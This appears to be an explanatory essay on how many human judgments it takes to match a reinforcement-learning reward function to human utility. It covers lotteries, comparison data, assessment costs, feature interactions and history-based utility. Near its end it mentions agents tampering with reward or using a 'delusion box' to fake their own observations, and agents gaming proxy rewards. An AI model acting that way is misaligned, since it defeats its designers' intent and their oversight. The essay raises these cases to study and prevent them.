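# How many situations people must assess to match a reward function to human utility

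## Rewards, utilities and the cost of a human judgment

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step of an agent's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, engineers train an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, to make the total of those numbers large, so the rule largely determines what the agent does. A few tasks have an obvious rule. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for every other. Most tasks outside games have no such rule, because people care about many things and cannot write down how much every possible state of the world matters to them. Engineers therefore often fit the reward function to human judgments. They show people things the agent might do or bring about, ask how good these are, and adjust the function until it agrees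 with the answers.

The question of how many situations people must judge before a reward function matches what they value has no settled name. Researchers in value learning, decision analysis, preference-based reinforcement learning and language model training have worked on parts of it, often using different words for the same ideas.

### A robot in a kitchen

Suppose a household buys a robot to tidy its kitchen every evening. The reward function might give 1 point for each dish the robot puts away and take off 5 for each dish it breaks. The *return* is the total reward over a course of behaviour, here one evening. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is 1 if late rewards count as much as early ones and smaller if they count for less.

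*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome or course of events is for the people concerned, assigned so that better prospects have higher expected utility. A prospect is an option whose outcome may be uncertain, and its expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat "return" and "utility" as two fields' names for the score of a whole course of behaviour. In the kitchen example it helps to keep them separate, because the return is calculated from the robot's reward function while the utility depends on what the household wants, and the two may not agree.

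A *situation* is whatever a person is given to judge. It can be a photograph of the kitchen, a half-minute clip of the robot loading the dishwasher, or a log of everything the robot has done and observed since it arrived. An *assessment* is one human judgment of one situation, and the person who makes it is an *assessor*.

A *feature* is a measurable property of a situation, such as the number of dishes in the sink or the distance between the robot's arm and a hot stove. Some features matter only because they go along with something people value. The household wants an empty sink because it makes the kitchen more pleasant to cook in, which no sensor measures. An empty sink is therefore a *surrogate feature*, one that stands in for utility because the two vary together. It is a good surrogate if they still vary together when the robot tries to empty the sink by any means available. If the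 robot throws the plates in the bin, the surrogate is a bad one, because the sink is empty but the household is no better off.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives a procedure for this step from values to measurements. The designer lists the objectives of a task and asks why each one matters, until only fundamental ones remain, and then looks for measurable variables that capture them. For a self-driving car, "drive smoothly" matters because it keeps passengers comfortable, and a satisfaction score can serve as a proxy for comfort. Shi and Knox warn that an agent can game such a proxy, and advise using several at once, so that gaming all of them requires behaviour close to the real objective. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 of them rewarded habits that usually accompany good driving,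 such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. In one of these, set in a racing game, the developers reported that their cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

### Calibration, and why a ranking is too little

*Calibration* here means adjusting a reward function until its returns agree with utility, up to a choice of zero and unit. (The word also commonly refers to the accuracy of stated probabilities, but not here.) The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If u is a correct utility scale for somebody, then so is a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b. This change of scale, called a positive linear transformation, preserves every comparison of expected values, so returns that differ from utility only in this way order all prospects correctly.

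This freedom applies to returns, not to single rewards. Adding 1 point to every step of the robot's evening would reward it for working slowly. But two reward functions can differ step by step and still agree on everything that matters, for instance if one rewards a clean counter as the robot wipes it and the other does so at the end of the evening. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which of these differences can never show up in human judgments.

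Ranking outcomes in the right order is enough for a reward function when the result of each of the robot's actions is certain, but not when it is uncertain. For example, a robot might leave the kitchen tidy, leave it untouched, or break a vase that the household loves, in order from best to worst. Here are two reward functions that rank these outcomes identically.

| | Return under A | Return under B |
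|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 10 | 10 |
| Untouched | 0 | 0 |
| Vase broken | −10 | −190 |
| Tidying with a 10% risk to the vase | 8 | −10 |

The last row is the expected return, which is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 for A and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−190) = −10 for B. The robot therefore does better to get to work under A and to leave the kitchen alone under B. Ranking the three outcomes can't show which function is right, since both fit the ranking.

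A question about risk can show which reward function matches the owner's utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces the method to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The owner is offered a choice between an untouched kitchen for certain and a lottery that yields a tidy kitchen with probability p and a broken vase otherwise, and p is varied until the owner is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.95, and we set the utility of the broken vase at 0 and of the tidy kitchen at 1, then the untouched kitchen has utility 0.95, the expected utility of the lottery. Function B is calibrated, because its returns equal 200u − 190 for all three outcomes, where u is the outcome's utility. Function A has its point of indifference at p = 0.5, so under it the robot would tidy even if the vase had only a slightly better than even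 chance of surviving.

Errors of this kind occur in published work. Knox and colleagues could compute the relevant returns for nine reward functions from the driving literature. In seven of them, a drive that ends in a collision halfway earned more than leaving the car parked, so even the ranking was wrong. The other two ranked the outcomes correctly, but the differences in return between those outcomes were wrong. Even under the most cautious of the nine, driving earned more than staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. Real-world safety is the wrong standard for one of the nine, which came from the racing game, but it applies to the other eight.

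Health economists routinely use the lottery method, which they call the standard gamble. YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016) describes a version in which a person chooses between living some years in a given state of illness and taking a gamble that leads either to the same years in full health or to immediate death. If the person is indifferent when the chance of survival is 75 per cent, the state of illness has a utility of 0.75. The method assumes that people can handle such probabilities and have no special preference for certainty, and both assumptions are doubtful.

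The construction also needs a person who can compare any two prospects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers do not think rationality demands this. It also does not show how one person's utilities compare with another's. Two members of the household may both settle on 95 per cent, although one would grieve over the vase for a year and the other would hardly care, because each has only placed the untouched kitchen on their own scale. A robot that serves both needs a further assumption about how to weigh one person's utilities against the other's.

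### What an assessment can look like

Offering lotteries is only one way to ask. The table gives the main forms of assessment, as they might occur in the kitchen.

| Form | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Seven out of ten for tonight's work | A position on a scale, provided the assessor's steps are equal in size |
| Comparison | Tonight was better than last night | Which of the two has the higher utility, with no hint of the gap |
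| Comparison with a lottery | Untouched for sure, or a 95% chance of tidy and a 5% chance of a broken vase | How far apart the outcomes lie |
| Correction | The owner pushes the arm away from the stove | The new movement beats the old one, and probably beats other corrections the owner could have made |
| Approval | Thumbs up or thumbs down | Whether the behaviour was at least as good as the assessor expected |

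*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that one model covers nearly all of these and more. In the model, whatever people do is a choice from a set of options, and they tend to choose the option with the higher reward. Someone who switches the robot off has in effect chosen an evening in which it stopped over one in which it carried on. Someone who demonstrates how to stack plates has chosen that way over every other way of stacking them. The options are often implicit, however, and an engineer who guesses them wrongly will infer the wrong reward.

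Developers of language models have relied mostly on plain comparisons. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of returns, not the spacing between them. The order alone is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Assessors who make mistakes can reveal more. If people err often when two situations are nearly equal in value and rarely when they are far apart, the frequency of errors measures the distance. This works only if the errors follow the assumed pattern exactly and people judge the same pair repeatedly.

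Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that neither condition holds in practice. Nearly everybody prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everybody prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the frequencies are similar even though the stakes are very different. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison per pair. The paper proves that comparisons alone cannot always identify the best model. If two models differ on two prompts and each is better on one, two people may agree about which answer is better on both prompts but disagree about which prompt matters more. They then give identical comparisons but prefer different models, so any method that uses only the comparisons will pick the wrong model for one of them.

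Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask assessors how much money the better answer would be worth. Five assessors did this for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and reported informally that it took 6 to 10 per cent longer than simply choosing the better one. In a small test with 401 cases, assessors could also say which of two whole models they preferred. Training on the money figures favoured the right model 90 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for training on choices. That is a real gain for little extra effort, though it relies on sums that assessors stated but did not have to pay.

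Scores should give the same information more directly, but people give them less consistently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares both methods on paintings. Experts agreed with one another more when they judged pairs than when they scored single works, across almost every category and aspect of the paintings.

### What it costs to ask

The bill for calibrating a reward function is a product of four numbers:

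cost = number of situations × judgments per situation × time per judgment × wage

Time per judgment depends mostly on how much there is to read or watch. Short texts take little time. The assessors in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) labelled TikTok comments for about 8 cents each, at £9 an hour. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), judging a chatbot's response took just under a minute on average. Choosing between two long answers to a deliberately hard question took 419 seconds in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). Judging the full record of an AI agent's work takes longer still. *Counsel* (2026) gives a figure of 20 to 30 minutes per record, and the failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged about 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too much for its four assessors to read unaided at a reasonable speed.

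Since most of that time is spent taking in the material, a second question about the same material can add little time. Marking the good and bad passages in the two long answers added 9 per cent to the 419 seconds and yielded about ten training pairs instead of one. Explanations add more time, and the total rose to about six minutes when the *PERSONAJUDGE* assessors also talked through their reasons.

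Experts are paid more, and their judgments often take longer. In *GDPval* (2025), people from the relevant occupations took over an hour for each comparison of pieces of professional work. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), engineers with at least three years' experience took 68 minutes per case to compare two ways of testing an AI agent. A household can judge for itself whether its kitchen is tidy, but it might need an electrician to check whether the robot has left the wiring safe.

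One judgment per situation would be enough if everybody agreed, but even experts differ. Those in *GDPval* agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. Agreement is lower when the records are long. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) had computer science students find the cause of failure in agent runs. When two students studied the same run, they named the same responsible role in 66 per cent of cases and the same step in only 40 per cent. Project leaders therefore pay for repeated judgments. For *OSReward* (2026), three people judged every run, with a further review where they differed, and the whole effort took roughly 800 hours.

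Repeat judgments of the same item are not always the best use of the money. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends saving them for items people are likely to disagree on. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, for two-way comparisons and under particular assumptions, a large enough budget can be better spent on new items than on second opinions. If two members of the household want different things, a third opinion will not remove the difference.

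If three people each spend one minute on each of 1,000 clips of the kitchen robot, at $20 an hour, the work takes 50 hours and costs $1,000. One procedure for which *MAADBench* (2026) estimates the cost is much more thorough. A first assessor spends 35 minutes on each record and four others spend 20 minutes each, for a total of 115 minutes, or about $38 at the same wage. Checking 1,000 long records that thoroughly would cost about $38,000.

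The $38 record costs between 400 and 500 times as much as the 8-cent comment. The number of situations can vary far more than that. It stays small if a few features track utility, and it is largest if each situation is a full history of what the agent has done and observed. Whether people can afford to calibrate a reward function therefore depends first on what determines that number, and then on what can reduce it or any of the other three.

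## Why the number of assessments depends on features

The number of situations people must judge depends on how much a judgment of one situation reveals about the others. If the household in the kitchen example cares only about clean dishes and broken glasses, its opinion of one evening helps predict its opinion of every other evening, because each has some number of both. One opinion doesn't help predict the others if every evening is good or bad for its own reasons.

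### When only the weights are unknown

In the most favourable case, utility is a weighted sum of d features that a machine can measure:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x₁ might be the number of dishes put away and x₂ the minutes of noise, while the weights w₁ and w₂ are how much each matters. The robot's sensors measure the x's, so people only have to supply the weights. Suppose the owners would put up with somewhere between 0 and 16 minutes of noise for one more clean dish. An engineer asks whether they would accept 8 more minutes of noise for the extra dish, and either answer halves the range. A second question, about 4 or 12 minutes depending on the first answer, halves it again. Seven answers narrow it to an eighth of a minute, less than 1 per cent of the original range.

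Each weight therefore takes about log₂(1/e) answers, where e is the desired precision as a fraction of the initial range, so d weights take about d log₂(1/e). For a precision of 1 per cent, this is 33 answers for five features and 133 for twenty. The exact figures are slightly lower because one weight can serve as the unit. Other yes-or-no questions could not reduce the number by much, because there are about (1/e)^d sets of weights to tell apart and k answers can distinguish at most 2^k.

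Shi and Knox build a full procedure around this case. The first step, described earlier, turns objectives into measurable variables. The second step shortens the list of variables, which leaves fewer weights to ask about. Variables often cause one another, and a variable adds little if the reward function already covers all its causes. The designer draws the causal links as a graph, assigns a cost to measuring each variable, and computes the lowest-cost set that intercepts every causal path to a variable that matters.

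The third step finds the weights. Every possible set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per variable, and each comparison rules out all the points on one side of a plane. An algorithm chooses each comparison so that its plane passes through the middle of the remaining region. The number of comparisons needed is O(n log κ), where n is the number of variables in the reward function and κ (kappa) is nR/ε. R is the radius of the starting region, and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. The O means the formula holds up to a constant factor. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, κ is 500 for five variables and 2,000 for twenty, so n log₂ κ is about 45 and 219. The number of comparisons thus grows only slightly faster than the number of variables.

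This bound holds only if every answer is correct. Each question splits the set of weights that are still possible, so either answer is consistent with all the earlier ones. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that a mistaken answer permanently rules out the true weights without ever producing a contradiction. The algorithm also invents the situations it asks about, and some of them may be impossible for any robot to bring about. Shi and Knox report no trial with people.

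They also assume that a weighted sum is the right form. They defend this partly by saying that designers can build any curves or interactions into the features themselves. That is true, but it moves the difficulty from the weights to the features. In the extreme case, the only feature could be "how good the evening was", which would be no easier to measure than before.

### When preferences allow a sum

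Decision analysts have studied what a person's preferences must be like for a sum to represent them. They call their theory multi-attribute utility theory, where an "attribute" is a feature. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) summarizes the theory and refers readers to Keeney's book with Howard Raiffa for details. The theory rests on two main conditions.

A pair of features is *preferentially independent* of the rest if the trade-off between the two does not depend on the levels of the other features. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, found that their own preferences broke this condition. They imagined living on a farm or in a city apartment, with a drive to work of 20 minutes or an hour. They preferred the farm with the long drive to the apartment with the short drive if a high-speed transport system was nearby, and the reverse if it wasn't.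 All else being equal, they always preferred the farm, the shorter drive and having the transport system. So adding up a separate value for each feature can fail to match a person's preferences, even when the person always prefers the same level of each feature, all else being equal.

A feature is *utility independent* of the other features if preferences between lotteries over it do not depend on their levels. In another of Winterfeldt and Fischer's examples, a person chooses between $15 for certain and an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50. The person might gamble if they get a colour television either way, but might take the $15 if there is no television to console them for a loss. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, points out that this condition is the stronger of the two because a certain outcome is a lottery with one possible result.

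Keeney's main theorem applies to three or more features. Suppose that one of them is utility independent of the rest, and that every pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. Then utility must have one of two forms, additive or multiplicative:

u = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁(x₁)) × … × (1 + kkₙuₙ(xₙ))

Each uᵢ is a utility scale from 0 to 1 for a single feature, each kᵢ is a weight, and k follows from the weights. Both forms require n scales and n weights, and people never have to consider trade-offs among more than two features at a time. The multiplicative form also allows a simple kind of interaction between features without requiring any more information.

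The additive form needs a further condition, *additive independence*. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, define it as indifference between any two lotteries that give the same chances for each feature taken separately. Winterfeldt and Fischer use two lotteries to show how easily it fails. The first gives an even chance of a new Porsche with $4,000 or an old Volkswagen with no money. The second gives an even chance of the Porsche with no money or the Volkswagen with $4,000. Both offer a 50 per cent chance of the Porsche and a 50 per cent chance of the money, so they are equally good under an additive utility. Winterfeldt and Fischer expect most people to prefer the second because it avoids the risk of getting the Volkswagen and no money.

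A hot hob is harmless on its own, and so is a tea towel lying on a cold one, but a towel on a hot hob can start a fire. A reward function that adds one number for the hob and another for the towel can't represent this danger.

As with reward functions A and B earlier, a sum that correctly ranks outcomes that are certain may still be wrong about risks. If F is such a sum, its logarithm ranks all outcomes in the same order but gives different expected values. Shi and Knox's comparisons can therefore determine the weights without determining how much risk the household would accept. A few lottery questions can then trace the curve that converts F to utility, because its only input is the total F.

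Winterfeldt and Fischer concede that nobody can verify these conditions, since they cover an unlimited number of combinations. They advise analysts to devise easy choices that would expose a violation. They and Keeney also defend the simple forms as approximations, and Winterfeldt and Fischer report that sums work rather well when utility rises or falls steadily with each feature. This is more reassuring for a person choosing among a few job offers than for a robot that searches for whatever scores highest, because the search may lead the robot to unusual combinations where the approximation is worst.

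### When the features interact

People must make more assessments when features don't contribute independently to utility. Suppose five yes-or-no features describe a kitchen at the end of an evening: dishes away, floor clean, hob off, window shut, cat fed. If utility is additive, six numbers determine it, one for a kitchen where every answer is no and one for the difference made by each of the five yeses. If the features can interact in any way, each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations needs its own number.

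With twenty features, the additive case needs 21 numbers and the general case needs 1,048,576. At 30 seconds per assessment, the additive case takes about ten minutes. Even with only one judgment per combination, the general case takes about 8,700 hours, which is more than four years of full-time work and costs about $175,000 at $20 an hour.

Decision analysts have a form of utility function that allows for every interaction between features, which Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) call the multilinear decomposition in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*. It has one coefficient for every subset of the features, so it is practical when there are few of them. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem used it to model how twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landing an aircraft. There were three features (cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel), so each pilot's utility function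 needed three scales and 2³ = 8 constants. Yntema and Klem compared the function's predictions with the pilot's choices between 40 pairs of landings and found the results satisfactory. But the number of constants doubles with every added feature. If all the features are yes-or-no, the form can represent any utility function, so it requires no fewer assessments than judging every combination of features separately.

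*Generalized additive independence* lies between the two extremes. Utility is a sum of terms that each involve only a few features, so the hob and the towel can share a term while the cat has its own. If twenty yes-or-no features interact only in pairs, a person must assess 211 numbers (one baseline, 20 single effects and 190 pair effects), which takes under two hours.

One complication is that the engineer has to know which features interact. Another is that when terms overlap, a single term has no meaning of its own, as Braziunas and Boutilier show. If one term covers features 1 and 2 and another covers features 2 and 3, an amount that depends only on feature 2 can be moved from one term to the other without changing any total, so a question about how good a term is has no definite answer. Braziunas and Boutilier avoid this by holding the neighbouring features at default values while they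 ask.

The small numbers also depend on the assumption that utility is additive across all 1,048,576 combinations of features, which the assessments do not test. If an engineer assesses the baseline and the 20 situations that differ from it in one feature, some additive function will fit the 21 answers perfectly even if utility is not additive. Further assessments might reveal an exception, but only assessing every combination could show that there are none.

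### When one situation reveals nothing about another

In the general case, where the situations have no features, a person must assess all N of them if their utilities are unrelated. Someone who has assessed all but one still knows nothing about the last, which might be the best of them or disastrous.

Asking people to compare pairs of situations doesn't avoid this problem. N situations can be ranked in N! = N × (N − 1) × … × 1 orders, and each comparison can at best halve the number of orders that remain possible, so ranking them takes at least log₂(N!) comparisons. That is 22 for ten situations, about 8,530 for a thousand, and about 19.5 million for the 1,048,576 combinations of twenty features. The ranking also doesn't show how much better one situation is than another.

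Knowing the features of objects can also reduce the number of comparisons needed to rank them. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) assumes that each object has a known position in a space of d dimensions and that people prefer objects closer to some unknown ideal point. Under this assumption, the number of possible rankings of n objects falls from n! to roughly n^(2d). For a thousand objects in two dimensions, the minimum number of comparisons drops from about 8,530 to about 40. Similarly, optometrists can find the right lenses among millions of possible prescriptions with a handful of "better or worse?" questions because they understand how prescriptions relate to one another.

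Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm comes within a constant factor of this minimum on average, by skipping every comparison whose result follows from earlier answers. Someone who picks the comparisons at random in advance needs almost all of the 499,500 possible pairs. Some arrangements are much worse than the average and can take at least 999 comparisons, even in two dimensions. The algorithm also needs to be given the positions beforehand, so it saves assessments only where somebody has already found the features.

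### When utility is merely smooth

When features vary by degrees, similar situations tend to have similar utility, so people need to assess fewer of them than if situations were unrelated. For example, moving a cup by a centimetre hardly changes how good a kitchen is. Suppose that d features each run from 0 to 1 and that utility has a steepest slope L, meaning that utility changes by at most L × h if no feature changes by more than h. The aim is to estimate the utility of every situation to within an error e.

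A grid does this. Divide the range of each feature into p equal parts, which splits the space into p^d small boxes, and assess the situation at the centre of each box. No situation differs from the centre of its box by more than 1/(2p) in any feature, so its utility differs from the assessed one by at most L/(2p). This is no more than e if p is at least L/(2e). The grid therefore takes about

(L/2e)^d

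assessments. With L = 1 and e = 0.1, that is 5 for one feature and 25 for two.

No method can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer than p^d assessments. Nesterov (2012) gives the reason in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, for the related problem of finding a function's lowest point. Suppose an engineer asks for fewer assessments and gets the answer 0 every time. At least one of the p^d boxes then contains no assessed situation. At the centre of that box, the utility could be as high as L/(2p) or as low as −L/(2p) and still return to 0 at the walls without its slope exceeding L. Both cases give the same answers, so any estimate for the centre must be wrong by at least L/(2p) in one of them. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help, because all the answers are 0.

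According to *A Lipschitz Matrix for Parameter Reduction in Computational Science* (2019), anyone who cannot estimate such a function to within a given error everywhere also cannot be sure of finding its best point to within that error. A robot that only has to find the best evening therefore faces much the same difficulty as one that has to estimate the value of every evening. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) concludes that the search for the best point is "essentially doomed" when there are many dimensions.

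The table shows how the number of assessments grows under each assumption. The first three columns of counts are for yes-or-no features, and the last is for features that vary by degrees, with L = 1 and e = 0.1.

| Features | Additive | Interactions in pairs only | Any interaction | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 | 9,765,625 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 | about 95 trillion |

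The number of assessments also depends on the slope, L. L is large near a hot stove, where a few centimetres can separate a safe arm movement from one that starts a fire. If L is 10 instead of 1, the number for five smooth features rises from 3,125 to over 300 million. The number also grows with each added feature, and the extreme case is a description that records everything the agent has done and observed, because it gains new features at every step.

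Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Krieg and Ullrich (2026) show in *Approximation of Functions* that it makes some problems practically impossible to solve, and they collect assumptions about structure that remove it. The simplest is that most features don't affect utility. If only three of the twenty smooth features do, and the engineer knows which three, the number of assessments falls from 95 trillion to 125.

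The grid bound is also a worst-case bound, giving the number of assessments that guarantees a small error for every utility function with the given slope. A household's actual utility may be much easier to learn, depending on how human values are structured. An engineer who accepts occasional errors can also manage with fewer assessments.

### Whether human values have a compact structure

People care about far more outcomes than they ever judge. An AI system that learns from their behaviour or answers gets evidence of their attitudes to some outcomes and has to predict the rest. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the *value generalization problem*. For example, de Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had the chance to show it.

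People seem to value fast cars, freedom of speech, national holidays and the survival of the tiger, with no obvious common measure. Matching a reward function to human utility would be easy if they valued everything in proportion to the pleasure it gives. Statistical prediction works in some areas, such as music, where Spotify can predict which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy because many other people have similar tastes. It works less well for highly personal circumstances, and not at all for events that have never happened. The problem also grows with the power of the system, because a program that could cause a new kind of catastrophe needs to predict people's attitudes to it, whereas one that picks the next song only needs to predict their attitudes to songs.

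De Font-Reaulx's answer is that values have a structure that makes them predictable. Most things matter to people because of their effects on other things that matter more fundamentally. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values health. An AI system could make the same kind of inference from one value to another if it represented why people value things as well as how much. He proposes this formula for the value of an outcome o:

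V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. Each impact is how much o changes the expected value connected with another outcome xᵢ. Suppose that having the flu has a value of −100, not having it has a value of 0, and a vaccination lowers the risk from 20 to 5 per cent. Being vaccinated then raises the expected value from −20 to −5, so it is worth 15, but it is worth nothing for somebody who is already immune.

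If most values are of this kind, a short list of basic values and a good model of cause and effect could replace many assessments. The members of a household would not need to say what they think of a robot that leaves the gas on, because that follows from their wish to stay alive. De Font-Reaulx supports his view by noting that people successfully predict one another's values in everyday life, and by citing findings in neuroscience that people's motivation involves calculations of expected value.

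The everyday evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because nearly everybody dislikes scorpions and catastrophes, so the direction of a stranger's preference is easy to predict. Calibration also requires knowing the size of the preference, such as how much risk to the vase the owners would accept, and strangers would probably guess that badly.

The formula also doesn't specify how many things people value for their own sake, and that number determines how many questions remain. If the tiger's survival is one of them, somebody has to ask about it. Because it adds up the impacts one by one, the formula is additive and will go wrong where outcomes interact, as with the hob and the towel. An AI system would also need to know people's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because they think it is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should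 help them smoke. He has not tested his proposal on real judgments.

The reward functions that engineers write depend on features. A game awards points for touchdowns or for dots eaten, and nobody writes down a separate number for each of a trillion states. This practice is evidence of what engineers can specify rather than of how human utility is structured. The driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed were all compact, and many rewarded the wrong thing.

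### No structure, or structure that nobody has written down

A utility function can look very complicated for two reasons. It may have no compact structure, in which case the large numbers in the table apply in full, and people would have to assess a huge number of situations or accept that the reward function will be wrong about some of them. Or utility may depend in a regular way on a manageable number of features that nobody has specified. The main work is then to find those features, for instance by asking people which ones matter, and people may need to assess only a few situations afterward.

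One reason to think human values are closer to the second case is that people can give an opinion about kitchens they have never seen, usually within seconds. Nobody has a list of a million kitchens in their head, so the opinion must come from something much smaller. It may still be too large and complicated for anyone to write down, and it need not resemble a weighted sum, but it suggests that the utilities of different situations are at least partly related.

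Even so, a rule with a short description may still require many assessments to find. Suppose that, of the 1,048,576 combinations of twenty yes-or-no features, exactly one leads to a fire and all the others are equally good. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to state which combination is dangerous. But an engineer who can only ask people to assess one combination at a time learns almost nothing from each harmless one, and might need 1,048,575 assessments to find the exception. If the owner knows what causes the fire, they could identify the dangerous combination in one sentence.

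## Describing a situation by everything the agent did and saw

The counts in the last section depend on somebody having chosen the features. An engineer who doesn't know which features matter can put off the choice by keeping a full record. A *history* is the complete sequence of an agent's actions and observations up to some time. If the agent takes action a₁, makes observation o₁, takes action a₂ and so on, its history after m steps is

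h = a₁o₁a₂o₂ … aₘoₘ

With |A| possible actions and |O| possible observations, each step can turn out in |A| × |O| ways, so there are (|A||O|)^m histories of length m.

Suppose the kitchen robot has four actions (move, pick up, put down, wait) and four yes-or-no sensors, which together give 2⁴ = 16 possible readings. Each step then has 4 × 16 = 64 possible forms, so there are 64¹⁰ = 2⁶⁰ histories of ten steps, or about 10¹⁸. At 30 seconds each, eight billion people working day and night would need about 137 years to assess them all. Real robots have far richer sensors. A ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white picture has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 10³⁰, at every step.

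Many of these histories never occur. If the kitchen always responded to the same actions in the same way, the actions would determine the observations, and only 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 histories would be possible. That equals the number of combinations of twenty yes-or-no features, so assessing them would still take more than four years of full-time work. To identify the possible histories, the engineer would also need to know how the kitchen responds.

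### Why theorists accept the number

Researchers who study agents mathematically often let utility depend on the whole history anyway. They do this because, as Hibbard (2015) explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an agent's only information about an outcome is its own actions and observations. A history is therefore the most general description of an outcome the agent can have. Any shorter description might leave out something people care about.

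A description of an outcome often leaves out how it came about. A photograph of a tidy kitchen doesn't show whether the robot washed the plates or threw them away and ordered new ones on the household's account. A reader's comment on the online essay *Utility versus Reward function* gives the example of killing everyone and replacing them with happier people, which might produce a better world but would be a terrible way to do it. Hibbard adds that a utility function over histories can represent moral rules by giving a history a lower number for each rule the agent breaks, and a much lower one for a serious breach.

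Hibbard notes that every ranking of histories has a utility function that represents it, as long as the ranking covers every pair and contains no cycles. The size of the set of histories is not a problem in a proof, because the theorem guarantees that suitable numbers exist, and people can use the theorem without finding those numbers.

Including actions in the history has a drawback for anyone who has to collect people's assessments. Two different actions never lead to the same history, because each history includes the action that led to it. So a person's assessment of a kitchen that the robot tidied one way doesn't strictly apply to the same kitchen tidied another way. An engineer who applies it to both is assuming that the difference doesn't matter, and the full record was supposed to postpone that kind of choice.

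### From the value of a world to the value of a history

People mostly care about the world rather than a robot's records of it. The computer scientist Daniel Dewey warned in 2011 that an agent built to collect reward will change its surroundings to get more, whether or not this serves its designers. He proposed instead a *value learner*, which starts out unsure which utility function is right and learns from evidence. It scores a history under each candidate function and averages the scores, weighting each by how probable that function is given the evidence.

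In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) addressed Dewey's warning and a related one from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. They argued that an agent rewarded for what it observes would use the box to show itself whatever scores highest. Hibbard proposed basing utility on the agent's model of the world instead. He gave his dogs as an example. He couldn't see or hear them as he wrote, but he was content because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. A delusion would make it harder for him to look after them, so he had a reason to avoid one.

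In formal terms, the agent uses its history h to work out how probable each possible course of events z in the world is, and then averages:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z)

The sum runs over every course of events z that fits the history. Suppose the kitchen robot hears a crash from the next room, where the vase is kept, and this history makes it 20 per cent likely that the vase is broken. If an intact vase has utility 1 and a broken vase has utility 0, the history has utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

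This formula can greatly reduce the number of assessments because, as Hibbard observes, the sum simplifies if only a few facts about the world matter. If the only fact that matters is whether the vase is intact, people have to supply two utilities, and the robot's model of the world gives a probability for each of the 10¹⁸ histories. The designers still have to describe the vase in terms that will match something in a model the robot has yet to learn. Hibbard concedes that the description may match nothing, and he supports his approach with two small worked examples, not a general proof.

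Everitt and Hutter (2018) took the same approach in a more general setting in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report they later replaced with a paper on reward tampering. They assume the designer has a true utility function over the full sequence of states of the world. The agent never sees those states directly, so they convert the designer's function into one over histories by giving each history the expected true utility of the worlds that could have produced it. They can then compare it with the agent's utility function and bound the harm a mismatch can do.

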